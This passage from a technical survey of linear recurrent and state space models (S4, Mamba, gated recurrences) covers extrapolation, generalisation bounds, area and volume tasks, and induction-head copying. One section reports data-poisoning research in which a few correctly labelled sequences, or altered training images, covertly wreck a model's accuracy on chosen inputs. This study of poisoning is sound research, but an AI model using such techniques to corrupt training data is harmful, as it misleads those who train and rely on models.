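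The threshold is thus twice the teacher's dimension. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also show that this threshold is essentially necessary, because two different balanced teachers with r components can agree on their first 2r − 1 response values.

Balanced weights can arise from training when all weights start near zero. Early in training, the difference between B and the transpose of C shrinks exponentially, while their sum grows at the same rate. The paper proves that this produces nearly balanced weights with probability at least 0.75 for students with more than 20 components.

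### The experiments

The measured threshold fits the theorem. With a teacher of 5 components and a student of 40, the error on later response values was low when k exceeded 10 and high when k fell below it. Students with 100 and 200 components showed the same pattern. Some of these teachers had eigenvalues above 1, so their responses did not fade. These results suggest that extrapolation comes from a bias towards few state components, which still allows long memory, rather than from the bias towards short memory proposed in earlier work.

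Another teacher, a delay line with 10 components, broke the symmetry assumptions. It outputs each input nine steps later and nothing else. A student trained on sequences of length 8 had only zeros as targets, so it learned to output zero. With a training length of 18, the student's output diverged from the teacher's shortly after step 18. With a training length of 20, the student matched the teacher almost perfectly up to the longest length tested.

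The paper also tests nonlinear models by training GRUs to imitate a GRU with 10 components. The threshold was again sharp but lay near four times the teacher's dimension, and the paper does not explain the difference. A student with 100 components failed when k was 30 and succeeded when it was 60. In the memoryless setting, LSTMs and GRUs with 30 components trained on five steps stayed accurate up to step 15. Linear networks did too, even from ordinary, non-symmetric starting weights. When false labels were added for later steps, the same architectures still fitted the first five steps but failed after that. Solutions that fit the first five steps and fail later therefore exist, but the successful runs did not reach them.

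The theory is weaker when training does not reach zero loss. For stable teachers, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that a small enough loss guarantees an error below ε for the first q response values. Their proof requires a loss of order ε^(4r(q−1)). For a one-component teacher (r = 1), with ε = 0.1 and q = 20, the loss must be about 10^(−76). Training never gets near this value, so the good results in practice must have some further explanation.

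### Finite data and larger steps

Later work keeps the basic finding but shows that it depends on conditions the 2022 theorems leave out. In *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) replace unlimited data with a finite training set and derive an equation for how each diagonal entry of A changes during training. When the entries start near zero, they barely move until one passes a threshold and grows quickly. The rest stay small, so the solution is low-dimensional. A training sequence with a large value in the next-to-last position adds a constant term to the equation for every entry, and the entries then grow together.

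They prove that adding a single training sequence can stop a student from extrapolating. A student trained on one example, a 1 followed by zeros, learns a two-component teacher well enough to extrapolate. If a second example is added, with the 1 in the next-to-last position and a correct label from the teacher, the same student fits both examples perfectly but is wrong elsewhere. This is compatible with the 2022 theorem because, although the student is balanced, only the final output has a label, so the two examples fix just two response values. If the data had fixed all the response values, the moment argument would have guaranteed the right continuation.

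In a less restricted experiment, adding such sequences raised the error from 0.19 to 16.6, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Adding 5,000 subtly altered but correctly labelled images to the 45,000 used to train a full S4 network reduced its accuracy on ten chosen test images from 90% to 0%. Those test images were new but of the usual length, so the result shows that the bias is fragile but does not measure extrapolation. The theorems also cover only small sets of starting points near zero, whereas S4 normally starts from eigenvalues chosen for long memory.

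The learning rate also affects how a linear system behaves beyond the training length. Kamber and Parhi trained a linear student with 128 components to predict the next observation from a noisy linear system, on sequences of 4, 8 or 16 steps. Every best solution here has the same response within the training length. They trained until the loss was optimal to within machine precision, then tested the students on 10,000 steps. Learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017 gave errors close to those of the best possible predictor. Larger rates pushed training to the "edge of stability", where the curvature of the loss hovers around the highest value at which training is stable for that learning rate. Every run that reached this edge failed beyond the training length, and in some the error grew exponentially. Among these runs, larger rates gave larger eigenvalues in the components that affect the output.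 Kamber and Parhi offer a hypothesis about the cause but do not prove it.

Training length alone cannot explain failures on long inputs. Kamber and Parhi's students had the same training length and the same response within it, yet behaved differently beyond it. This complicates Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's explanation, which attributes such failures to states that never occur in training.

Gated linear recurrences can also do well on linear data. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) trains a selective SSM on sequences of length 30 from 10,000 random linear systems, so the model has to infer each system from its sequence. On new systems at length 50, its error stays fairly stable, while the error of GPT-2, a transformer, clearly rises. However, this is a mild test because 50 steps is less than twice the training length.

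### Bounds on generalisation error

Another body of theory measures the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training sequences and its expected loss on new sequences from the same distribution. Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, bound this gap for stacks of fixed recurrences whose eigenvalues all have magnitude below 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

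gap ≤ (μKL + cL)/√N + M √(2 log(4/δ)/N)

Here N is the number of training sequences, K limits the size of the input sequence, L limits how fast the loss can change, and M is the largest possible loss. The constants μ and c depend on the layers, and the sequence length does not appear.

Stability makes it possible to continue a linear system beyond the training length. If a recurrence multiplies its state by at most β < 1 per step, the total weight on all past inputs is at most proportional to 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β), however long the input. The stability margin, 1 − β, enters μ once per layer, so a small margin can make the bound very large in a deep network.

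Honarpisheh, Bozdag and colleagues (2025) prove a similar bound for a single Mamba-style layer in *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention*. The bound requires the eigenvalues of the layer's continuous-time matrix A to have negative real parts. Because the inputs and weights are bounded, the step size cannot fall below some minimum, so every gate stays below some ρ < 1. The bound contains a factor that approaches ρ/(1 − ρ)² for long sequences.

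| Most that one step can keep (β or ρ) | Factor for a fixed recurrence, 1/(1 − β) | Factor for a gated one, ρ/(1 − ρ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The two columns come from proofs with different assumptions, so the larger numbers are not enough to conclude that gated models generalise worse. Both bounds weaken as memory lengthens. The gated bound is especially pessimistic because ρ is the value for the input on which the layer forgets least. A layer that keeps 99.9% of its state on noise and erases it on wanted tokens has a ρ of at least 0.999, however often it erases.

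The fixed bound implicitly depends on length because K limits the combined size of the whole sequence, which for tokens of size 1 is the square root of the number of tokens. Honarpisheh and colleagues object that inputs in deep learning rarely meet this assumption, and they limit the size of each token instead.

They also prove that without stability the dependence on length is unavoidable. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the capacity of the class, measured by how well it can fit random labels, grows at least exponentially with length. In their experiments, models that started slightly unstable either moved towards stability during training or failed to train, with failures more common on long sequences. For models that started on the boundary of stability, the gap between training and test loss showed no consistent trend as sequences lengthened.

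Those models trained and were tested at the same length, as the theorems assume. "Length-independent" means that the bound for training and testing at length 1,000 is no worse than the one for length 100. It does not cover training at 100 and testing at 1,000. Damping the ring student from the first example makes the difference plain. Let the ring multiply every number by 0.9 as it moves, and adjust C to compensate. The response is now

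1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.729, 0.365, 0.182, …

This student is stable with a margin of 0.1, and its training and test errors at length 3 are both zero. The bound therefore holds, but the student doesn't extrapolate: at step 4 its response is 0.729, while the teacher's is 0.125. The bound for selective layers in *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025) doesn't guarantee extrapolation either, because it assumes independent samples of one fixed length.

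### When a smaller class helps

Fixed recurrences form a smaller class than gated ones, since a gated recurrence becomes fixed when its gates ignore the input. In learning theory, a smaller class is often expected to generalise better, and this reasoning is sound for data from a linear teacher. A fixed student has only one transition to learn, while a gated student must also learn to keep its transition constant, even for input values that training never covered. The GRU experiment doesn't measure the effect of this extra requirement, because its teacher was also a GRU.

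A small class is not enough by itself, though. The ring student is a fixed recurrence with three components and still fails. The students in the 2022 experiments succeeded because they were further restricted to few effective components, which, according to the theorems, results from balanced weights. That restriction helps because the teacher also had few components.

When a task requires selecting relevant inputs, a larger model class can learn from fewer examples. Shandirasegaran, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, study a simplified Mamba layer on data that mix features relevant to the label with irrelevant ones. They prove that gradient descent aligns the gate with the relevant features, and that it needs fewer examples as the signal strengthens and the noise weakens.

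A bound on the generalisation gap also does not limit the training loss. Suppose the teacher outputs the product of its last two inputs. Doubling every input then quadruples the correct output but only doubles the output of a fixed linear recurrence with a linear readout. Adding components does not change this, and a small generalisation gap would guarantee only that the student is about as wrong on new sequences as on the training ones.

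## Computing the signed area of a path

A product of two inputs defeats any fixed recurrence with a linear readout. The signed area of a path is a running sum of such products, which makes it a convenient test for comparing fixed and gated recurrences. A point moves in the plane, and each token gives its latest step, Δx to the right and Δy upwards. After step t the correct output is

A_t = Σ_(u≤t) X_(u-1) Δy_u

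where X_(u-1) is the point's total movement to the right before step u. If the point moves parallel to the axes and returns to its start, A is the area inside the path, positive for an anticlockwise path and negative for a clockwise one. (A diagonal step adds a correction of ½ Δx Δy, which depends on that token alone.) Each term multiplies a remembered value by a new one.

### Why a fixed linear layer fails

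The doubling argument that rules out a product of two inputs applies to the area too:

output of a fixed linear layer: 2 × the old output

area: Σ (2X)(2Δy) = 4 × the old area

This argument does not rule out a readout that adds a constant, but the following one does. Let path P move 2 to the right and then pause, and let path Q pause and then move 1 up. Both have area 0. Their sum moves 2 to the right and then 1 up, which gives area 2. For any fixed recurrence with a linear readout, with or without an added constant, the outputs for P and Q add up to the output for P + Q plus the output for a path that never moves. But the correct areas for P and Q add up to 0, while those for the other two paths add up to 2. The sizes of the four errors therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one error is 0.5 or more, however wide the state is. Stacking more fixed layers does not help if the maps between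 them are also linear.

*Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) proves a similar bound for a sequence made from random bits Z_k, where C_1 = Z_1 and C_k = Z_k (1 − C_(k-1)). C_2 is 1 only when Z_1 = 0 and Z_2 = 1. By the same reasoning, a linear model's errors on the four possible pairs of bits add up to at least 1, or 1/4 on average if the bits are fair. The paper's lower bound is also 1/4, but it applies to the distribution of the outputs. It holds for fixed models of any width. A dense gated model with a two-dimensional state can come arbitrarily close to the correct distribution.

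### A gated recurrence with two numbers

Two state numbers are also enough for the area:

X_t = X_(t-1) + Δx_t

A_t = A_(t-1) + Δy_t X_(t-1)

The transition matrix has rows (1, 0) and (Δy_t, 1), so the current input sets its lower-left entry. In the example, the point moves anticlockwise around a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high.

| Step | Δx | Δy | X | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
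| 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Taking the same four steps in the order up, right, down, left gives A = −2. In exact arithmetic, the recurrence is correct for paths of any length because neither number decays.

### What each kind of recurrence can weigh

Muca Cirone and colleagues describe fixed and gated recurrences with one equation, a linear controlled differential equation. An ordinary differential equation moves its state forward as time passes. A controlled one moves it forward as some other path changes:

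dh_t = Σ_i A^i h_t dω^i_t + B dξ_t

The matrices A^i and B are constant, and the model computes the paths ω and ξ from the input. Changes in ω, the gate path, multiply the state, while changes in ξ add to it. The area recurrence has ω = Y, the total upward movement, and ξ = X. Setting ω_t = t gives the equation S4 starts from. Bloch, Walker and colleagues (2026) show in *Extending SSMs with the Exponentially Weighted Signature* that the gate path of each Mamba channel, which they call its clock, is the running total of the channel's step sizes.

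The theorem of Muca Cirone and colleagues identifies what each kind can approximate with a linear readout and a state of any size. Apart from a term for the starting state, the output has the form

y_t = ∫_0^t (weight on time s) · dξ_s

and the three kinds differ in the weights they allow.

| Recurrence | Weight on time s | Area | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | φ(t − s) | no | no |
| Diagonal gated | φ(ω_t − ω_s) | yes, as a limit | no |
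| Dense gated | Φ(ω between s and t) | yes | yes |

Here φ can be any continuous function, and Φ can be any continuous function of a whole stretch of the gate path. A fixed recurrence is thus a linear filter. In a diagonal gated recurrence, the weight depends on how far the gate path has moved since time s, but not on the route it took. In a dense gated recurrence, the weight can also depend on the route.

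To see where the area belongs, group the sum by horizontal steps. Each Δx_s counts once for every later upward step, so

A_t = Σ_s Δx_s (Y_t − Y_s)

The weight Y_t − Y_s varies from path to path even when t − s is the same, which rules out a fixed recurrence. But the weight is a difference of the gate path at two times, with φ(u) = u, so a diagonal gated recurrence can approximate the area, though only as a limit. Take one component that multiplies its state by 1 + εΔy_t and another that multiplies its state by 1, and let both add Δx_t. For small ε, their difference divided by ε is close to the area. For the rectangle, ε = 0.1 gives 1.8 and ε = 0.01 gives 1.98, while the correct value is 2.

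This approximation gets worse on longer paths. After one unit step right and a hundred unit steps up, the area is 100, but the two components with ε = 0.01 give about 170. A smaller ε reduces this error, but the readout multiplies rounding errors by 1/ε, which is then larger. The two-number recurrence has neither problem.

Volume is harder to compute than area. For a path with three channels, it is the running sum of each step in z times the x–y area so far. Suppose the path moves c in x, 1 in y and 1 in z, and then pauses. Its volume is c. If the z step comes before the y step, the volume is 0, so swapping these two steps must change the output by c. In a diagonal gated layer, whatever the x step stored passes through the same gates in either order, so it is scaled by the same factor. The swap therefore changes the output by an amount that does not depend on c, and the layer cannot give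 the right volumes for both c = 0 and c = 1.

When every bit in the first example is 1, the correct output alternates between 1 and 0. If the gates are exponentials of real numbers, a diagonal model with d components outputs a constant plus d exponentials, which crosses 1/2 at most d times. *Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations* therefore proves that the error is at least 1/2 once the sequence has d + 2 tokens.

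### Iterated integrals and stacked layers

The difference between diagonal and dense gates shows up when one substitutes the equation into itself. Without the additive term, the state is

h_t = (I + Σ_i A^i ∫ dω^i_s + Σ_(i,j) A^j A^i ∫∫_(s<u) dω^i_s dω^j_u + …) h_0

This series has one integral for every ordered list of channels. These are called iterated integrals, and together they form the signature of the path. The single integrals give the total movement in each channel, the double integrals include the area, and the triple integrals include the volume. The matrices determine only how much each integral contributes to the state.

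Diagonal matrices commute, so the double integral for "i before j" has the same coefficient as the one for "j before i". The two integrals sum to the product of the total movements in i and j, since the two areas fill a rectangle. The same happens at every level of the signature, so the result depends only on the total movement of the gate path. Dense matrices can give the two orders different coefficients. Linear combinations of the signature can approximate any continuous function on suitable compact sets of paths, which is why dense gating is so expressive.

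Stacking diagonal layers restores the dependence on order. The first layer computes the running area in x and y. The second uses z as its gate path and the changes in this area as its ξ, so it weights each change by the later movement in z, which gives the volume. A linear map between the layers is enough, because the multiplication takes place in the gates. A third layer can compute integrals over four channels, and each further layer adds one more. Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026), in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, study what happens when a model is too shallow for its task and derive an error bound that falls exponentially with depth.

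### Experiments on area and volume

Muca Cirone and colleagues tested this theory on two tasks, computing the area of two-channel paths and the volume of three-channel paths. They trained S4 and Mamba in three versions each: a single layer, two layers with a linear map between them, and two layers with a nonlinear map between them. A seventh model was a dense gated recurrence whose transition matrices stayed at their random starting values, so only its linear readout was trained. All models had states of 256 numbers.

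S4 needed the nonlinear map, and adding a second layer without it did not help. Mamba improved with a second layer but not with the nonlinearity on top of that. The untrained dense recurrence did well on both tasks. The state sizes compared are equal, but a dense 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 entries per gate channel, while a diagonal one has 256.

Walker, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a theorem in *Structured Linear CDEs* that explains the success of random matrices. If the entries are independent Gaussian numbers, the probability that some linear readout achieves any given accuracy approaches 1 as the state grows. They extend this to matrices that need less computation, including sparse ones and block-diagonal ones whose largest block grows with the state. On six real classification datasets, their diagonal gated model averaged 61.5% accuracy, the dense one 62.2% and the block-diagonal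 one 64.5%. They suggest that the dense model overfits because it has so many parameters.

*Log Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2024) tests models on an easier version of the task, in which they only have to give the sign of the integral. The data were 100,000 paths with six channels and 100 time points, and the four targets involved one, two, three and four channels. The fixed models were LRU and S5, and the gated ones were Mamba and S6. S6 is Mamba's selective recurrence placed in the same surrounding network as the fixed models. Each model had six blocks with nonlinear maps and a hidden state of 64 numbers. All four did well with one or two channels and less well with three. With four channels, only Mamba did well. S6 is also gated, so gating alone doesn't explain Mamba's lead.

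The advantage did not consistently carry over to real data. On the six datasets that Walker and colleagues used, Mamba averaged 58.6%, against 61.7% for LRU and 61.8% for S5, though results varied widely between data splits. On a heart-rate prediction task, Mamba had the lowest error of the four models.

*Bilinear Input Modulation for Mamba* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) tests products at a specific delay, using a series called NARMA-10. Each new value in the series is 0.1 plus three terms: 0.3 times the latest value, 0.05 times the latest value times the sum of the latest ten, and 1.5 times the product of the current input and the input nine steps earlier. The model therefore has to recall one old input and multiply it by the new one. Fujii and Yamakita trained on sequences of 50 steps and tested on 250, with the model running on its own predictions after the first 49. Standard Mamba had a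 mean squared error of 0.00422. A version with one shared state and adjusted diagonal gates reached 0.00343, and one with dense gates reached 0.00130. When the state was doubled from 8 to 16 numbers, the diagonal versions barely improved, but the dense version's error was less than 1/90 of standard Mamba's.

Dense gates can also make the state grow without limit. In Fujii and Yamakita's second task, a pendulum driven by delayed inputs, the dense version diverged in one of eleven training runs. Bloch and colleagues point out that the solution of an unrestricted linear controlled equation can grow exponentially with the total distance its path covers. Their alternative layer stores the iterated integrals directly and lets older contributions fade. With suitable clocks and decay rates, the size of each level has a bound that doesn't depend on that distance.

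### Counting factors instead of integrals

Another measure of the multiplications in a layer is the degree of its output as a polynomial in the input tokens, which is the largest number of factors in any term. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (AISTATS 2026) finds degree 1 for a fixed recurrence, degree 3 for linear attention and at least L + 3 for a selective layer on L tokens. The degree grows with length because a token's contribution passes through the gate of every later token, and each gate multiplies it by another function of the input.

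The paper's test task shows how such terms arise. The input is a string of bits, and the output at each position is the length of the current run of 1s. One gated number is enough:

h_t = x_t h_(t-1) + x_t

For the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, the successive states are 1, 2, 0, 1. After three tokens, the state is the polynomial x_3 + x_3x_2 + x_3x_2x_1, and each further token raises its degree by one.

On strings of 20 random bits, a single selective layer with 35 parameters reached 84.8% accuracy and two layers with 63 parameters reached 97.1%. The best attention model, with four layers and 380 parameters, reached 55.8%. On random polynomials of five inputs, the mean squared error was 9.06 for a selective layer with eight channels and 19.05 for the corresponding attention layer. Neither test included a fixed recurrence, so the results support the comparison with attention but not the one between degree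 1 and degree L + 3.

The analysis also covers a simplified layer that replaces the exponential in Mamba's gate with a polynomial and writes tokens into the state more simply. In a 12-layer language model, the polynomial gate alone raised perplexity only from 25.73 to 26.42, but both changes raised it to 31.12. The paper proves that four Mamba layers can express any polynomial of bounded degree.

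Degree is a coarse measure, however. A single diagonal gated layer cannot compute Volume, even though Volume has degree 3, far below L + 3 on long inputs. A high degree means that many tokens can multiply each other, but it doesn't guarantee that the layer can choose which products to form or in which order.

### Where the multiplication takes place

A fixed recurrence can compute the area if its readout is nonlinear. In the construction of Orvieto and colleagues, the recurrence stores the whole path and the readout computes the area from it. Of the 2L numbers in a path of L steps, only two never affect the final area, the first Δy (because X is still zero) and the last Δx (because no upward step follows). Any change to the others changes the area of some path, so the state has to distinguish all their possible values. For arbitrary real steps this takes at least 2L − 2 numbers, or 1,998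 for a path of 1,000 steps, whereas the gated recurrence needs two.

Real targets differ in how much nonlinearity they require. Orvieto and colleagues trained one fixed layer to imitate a predator–prey system, and a linear readout of its state gave a small error. For a second, much more nonlinear system, no linear readout learned anything useful. On sequences of 512 steps, that task needed a state with 256 components and a readout with 1,024 hidden units.

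Fixed recurrences can avoid the large state if the nonlinearity comes between two layers instead of after the last one. The first layer adds up the horizontal steps to get X. The nonlinear map then multiplies X_(t-1) by Δy_t at each position, and the second layer adds up the products. Each layer needs a state of only one number, and the result is the exact area at every length if the map multiplies exactly. This is consistent with the S4 result, which also depended on the nonlinear map between layers.

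An ordinary neural network multiplies only approximately, and only over the range of values it was trained on. The range of X grows with the length of the path. If each horizontal step is +1 or −1 at random, X is typically about 10 after 100 steps and about 100 after 10,000, so a network trained on the shorter paths would have to multiply values of X ten times larger than those in training. A gated recurrence avoids this problem because its update is linear in X and its gate depends only on Δy_t, whose range stays the same. A gate that is exact for single steps therefore gives the right product for an X of any size. A layer that multiplies two of its channels directly, as some SSMs do between recurrences, has the same advantage. The area and volume experiments trained and tested on paths of the same length, so they don't show whether trained models learn such solutions.

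## Copying chosen tokens and ignoring the rest

The gates in the area recurrence scale what the state already holds. A gate can also keep a token out of the state altogether, and researchers test this with two small tasks.

In selective copying, a few data tokens are scattered among noise tokens, followed by a row of markers. At the markers, the model must output the data tokens in their original order. In the induction-head task, a trigger token appears once earlier in the sequence and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed its first appearance. For example, if "Harry Potter" appears once in a text, the model should complete the next "Harry" with "Potter". The task is named after a mechanism inside transformers that may explain much of their ability to learn from a prompt. A model can recognise noise from the token alone, but it needs the preceding trigger to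 identify which token to copy in the induction-head task. This difference affects which gates can solve each task.

### Why distance is not enough

Ordinary copying has no noise, and each answer comes a fixed number of steps after its token. A weight of 1 at that distance and 0 everywhere else solves the task exactly.

A fixed linear recurrence with a linear readout cannot copy the chosen tokens when noise appears at unpredictable positions. Suppose noise is written as 0 and the markers follow four tokens. The correct output at the first marker is 3 for both 3, 0, 0, 7 and 0, 3, 0, 7, but the 3 is four steps back in the first sequence and three steps back in the second. The readout therefore needs a weight of 1 at both distances, so for 3, 7, 0, 0 it outputs 10 instead of 3.

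A nonlinear readout can do better but needs more memory. In the earlier recurrence with a factor of 0.1, which gives each token one digit, the sequence 3, 0, 0, 7 ends at 7.003 and 0, 3, 7, 0 ends at 0.73. A readout could find the non-zero digits, but noise tokens take up digits too, so 4,096 positions need 4,096 digits. If the factor is instead 0.1 for data tokens and 1 for noise, both sequences end at 7.3, and two digits are enough regardless of the amount of noise. The limit on copying long strings then applies only to the data tokens.

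Fixed recurrences can have trouble even with ordinary copying. Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models*, study diagonal recurrences that must delay their input by about t/2 steps and stay accurate up to step t. If the eigenvalues are real and smaller than 1 in magnitude, the number of components times the largest weight must be at least

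2^(t/2) / (32√t)

This is about 360 for t = 32 and about 7 × 10^35 for t = 256. With complex eigenvalues, t components with moderate weights are enough. In an experiment with t = 32, a real recurrence with 1,024 components had an error of 0.77 at best, where always answering zero gives 1. The contrast is less clear with gating. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that complex eigenvalues helped gated models on some tasks, while real ones did as well or better on others.

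### The results that introduced Mamba

Gu and Dao used selective copying in 2023 to argue for gating. The model had to memorise 16 data tokens in a sequence of 4,096 tokens. There were at most 15 kinds of data token, so the 16 carry at most 63 bits, which a small state can hold. All models had two layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each combination of recurrence and surrounding block.

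| Surrounding block | S4 (fixed) | Hyena (fixed) | S6 (gated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.3 | not tested | 97.0 |
| H3 | 57.0 | 30.1 | 99.7 |
| Mamba | 56.4 | 28.4 | 99.8 |

S6 is Mamba's selective recurrence. Hyena is a long convolution whose weights come from a small neural network. The H3 block multiplies the recurrence's input and output by other channels, and the Mamba block does something similar. These multiplications raise S4's score from 18.3% to 57.0%, but they combine values at the same position, so they cannot change how far a token's influence reaches. Replacing S4 with S6 helps far more, even in the plain block. The models were trained and tested at a single length, so the table provides no evidence about longer inputs.

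In the induction-head experiment, Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens, with a vocabulary of 16, and tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%.

| Model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (xPos) | 100 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 7.0 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
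| Hyena | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The transformer shown is the best of three and uses a position encoding designed for longer inputs. H3 and Hyena use fixed recurrences or convolutions and still reach 100% at the training length of 256 tokens, so weights that fit the task at that length exist. Their failure at 1,024 tokens is therefore a failure to generalise to longer inputs.

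For half of a stored token to survive a million steps, Mamba must multiply its state by at least 0.9999993 per step on average. It learned such weights from sequences of 256 tokens, which are too short to distinguish that factor from 0.9999. Mamba fitted the task at two learning rates but extrapolated better with the larger one, whereas larger rates ruined extrapolation in Kamber and Parhi's experiments with linear students.

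### What the gate depends on

In the bare S6 recurrence, the gate depends only on the current token, which is enough to ignore noise. In the induction-head task, a token such as 5 should enter the state only if it comes right after the trigger, but the gate has the same value either way.

Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, turn this into a theorem. They consider a single-number state with the update

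h_t = a(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t)

where a(x) lies strictly between −1 and 1 and the answer depends on whether the final state exceeds a threshold. With three tokens and sequences of length five, no choice of a and b solves the task.

The proof works by averaging. Let T be the trigger, let 1 and 2 be the other tokens, and suppose that every token has a = 0.5. Whatever the values of b and the starting state, the final states satisfy

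3 h(T122T) + h(22T1T) + 3 h(21T1T) = 4 h(21T2T) + 3 h(T211T)

The correct answer is 1 for every sequence on the left and 2 for every sequence on the right. The weights add up to 7 on both sides, so a weighted average of the states for answer 1 equals a weighted average of the states for answer 2. If a threshold separated the two groups, these averages would lie on opposite sides of it, so no such threshold exists. Zattra and colleagues find an identity of this kind for every combination of gates that the theorem allows.

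A gate that depends on the state avoids the problem. Their second theorem uses

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t, with g_t = 1/(1 + e^(−h_(t-1)))

This looks like the simplest Mamba update, except that g, the share of the state to overwrite, depends on the old state. The construction represents ordinary tokens by moderately negative numbers and the trigger by a very large positive one. The steps below use ordinary tokens at −22 and −23, a trigger at about 3.27 million (e^15) and a starting state of −10.

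| Token | Share overwritten | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| trigger | 0.000045 | 138 |
| −22 (the target) | 1 | −22 |
| −23 | 0.0000000003 | −22 |
| trigger | 0.0000000003 | −21.999 |

The first trigger is so large that even a tiny share of it makes the state positive, which lets the next token overwrite the whole state. The state is then so negative that almost nothing can enter, including the second trigger. The nearest token value to −21.999 is −22, the correct answer.

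The theorem covers every sequence length, but no single set of weights in Zattra and colleagues' construction works at all of them. Before the first trigger, every ordinary token pulls the state slightly below −10, which shrinks the share that the trigger can overwrite. With the numbers above, the trigger no longer makes the state positive after a run of about 23,000 −22s. Zattra and colleagues show that the trigger's value need only grow polynomially with the sequence length and vocabulary size.

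Wider layers trained by gradient descent behaved as the scalar theorems suggest. Each had 64 input channels with eight state values per channel, and no convolution or neural network around the recurrence. The induction-head sequences had 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. For selective copying, the layers had to reproduce five data tokens scattered among 100 blanks, and a copy counted only if all five were correct. The table gives the better result, in per cent, of versions with and without a constant term in the gate.

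| Gate depends on | Induction heads | Selective copying |
|---|---|---|
| Current input | 0.5 | 76.5 |
| Previous state | 83.6 | 27.5 |
| Both | 99.6 | 97.2 |
| Current input (S6) | 2.0 | 64.8 |

Adding the constant term to the state-dependent gate lowered its induction-head accuracy from 83.6% to 32.7%, although setting the constant to zero recovers the simpler gate. The larger model reached 99.4% when training started from a solution found without the constant, so it could represent a good solution but usually didn't find one when trained from random weights.

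State-dependent gates also make parallel training harder. As with the LSTM, it would need an iterative method like that of Danieli and colleagues, though diagonal gates need less computation because each number in the state depends only on its own previous value. Zattra and colleagues ran their models step by step.

### Why Mamba succeeds anyway

The theorem about input gates covers S6 with a single-number state, and S6 failed in the wider experiment too. Mamba's perfect score does not contradict this, because the Mamba block applies a short convolution before the recurrence, so the recurrence's input at each position is a mixture of the last few tokens. A gate computed from that mixture can be 0 right after a trigger, so that the next token replaces the state, and 1 everywhere else. The recurrence then only has to hold one flagged value, which resembles the flip-flop task of remembering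 the last value written. The second layer provides another way to solve the task, since the first layer can mark every token that follows a trigger.

Zattra and colleagues left out these parts to compare the gates alone. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which input-gated models solve the induction-head task using additional width and structure.

The convolution and the second layer alone do not explain Mamba's extrapolation. H3 also has a short convolution, and the H3 model in the experiment had two layers and twice as many parameters as Mamba (153,000 against 74,000). It fitted the task at 256 tokens but scored 39.5% at 1,024. The most important remaining difference is that H3's recurrence is fixed. In Mamba, the convolution gives the gate the information it needs to select which token to store, and the gate then preserves that token over a longer distance than any in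 training.

### A selective model built from fixed recurrences

Casti, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric SSMs with LTI Dynamics for Selective Sequence Modeling*, dispute the need for input-dependent transitions. Their first example is a fixed recurrence whose state has three numbers. Its two tokens, "data" and "blank", are each represented by a vector of three numbers. The output is 0.5 one step after a data token and 0 one step after a blank. This works because the blank's vector moves the state only in directions that don't affect the readout.

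This example shows that a fixed recurrence can respond to some tokens and not others, but the one here stores nothing, since its output returns to 0 as soon as a blank follows the data token. Selective copying also requires the state to stay unchanged during noise tokens, and a fixed transition acts on the state at every step, whatever the token is.

Their full model, the Geometric SSM, adds the missing part. Fixed recurrences turn the input u into a candidate output c. Another fixed recurrence processes the difference c − u, and a sigmoid function squeezes the result into a number s between 0 and 1. The output y then follows

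y(t+1) = (1 − s(t)) y(t) + s(t) c(t)

The last step makes the model input-dependent. It is an input-gated linear recurrence with state y and gate 1 − s. When s is close to 0, the model keeps its old output and ignores the current token. The trained matrices are all fixed, as Casti and colleagues say, and the gate is separate from them. The model is still not a linear time-invariant system, because doubling the input also changes s. The Fourier transform can speed up the fixed recurrences, but the last step needs merging or step-by-step computation because the weight on an old candidate is a product of gates.

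The design differs from S6 mainly in what the gate depends on. Here s comes from a recurrence with its own memory, so it can respond to a pattern of several tokens. Casti and colleagues tested this on an extended induction-head task whose trigger is a run of four tokens. They trained on sequences of 16 tokens with a vocabulary of eight and tested on sequences of up to 1,024. The Geometric SSM, with about 50 parameters, stayed above 99% accuracy at every length, while a single bare S6 layer with about 700 parameters fell below 20%. To detect the trigger, a gate that depends on one token at a time would need a vocabulary with a separate entry for every possible run of four, or 8^4 = 4,096 entries.

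S6 also did poorly with a single-token trigger, scoring 0.34 at length 128 against more than 0.99 for the Geometric SSM. Casti and colleagues suggest that Mamba's original success came more from its size and training than from its gates. The theorem of Zattra and colleagues offers a more specific reason for S6's low score, since a bare layer computes its gate without access to the previous token. A full Mamba block has that access, but the comparison did not include one.

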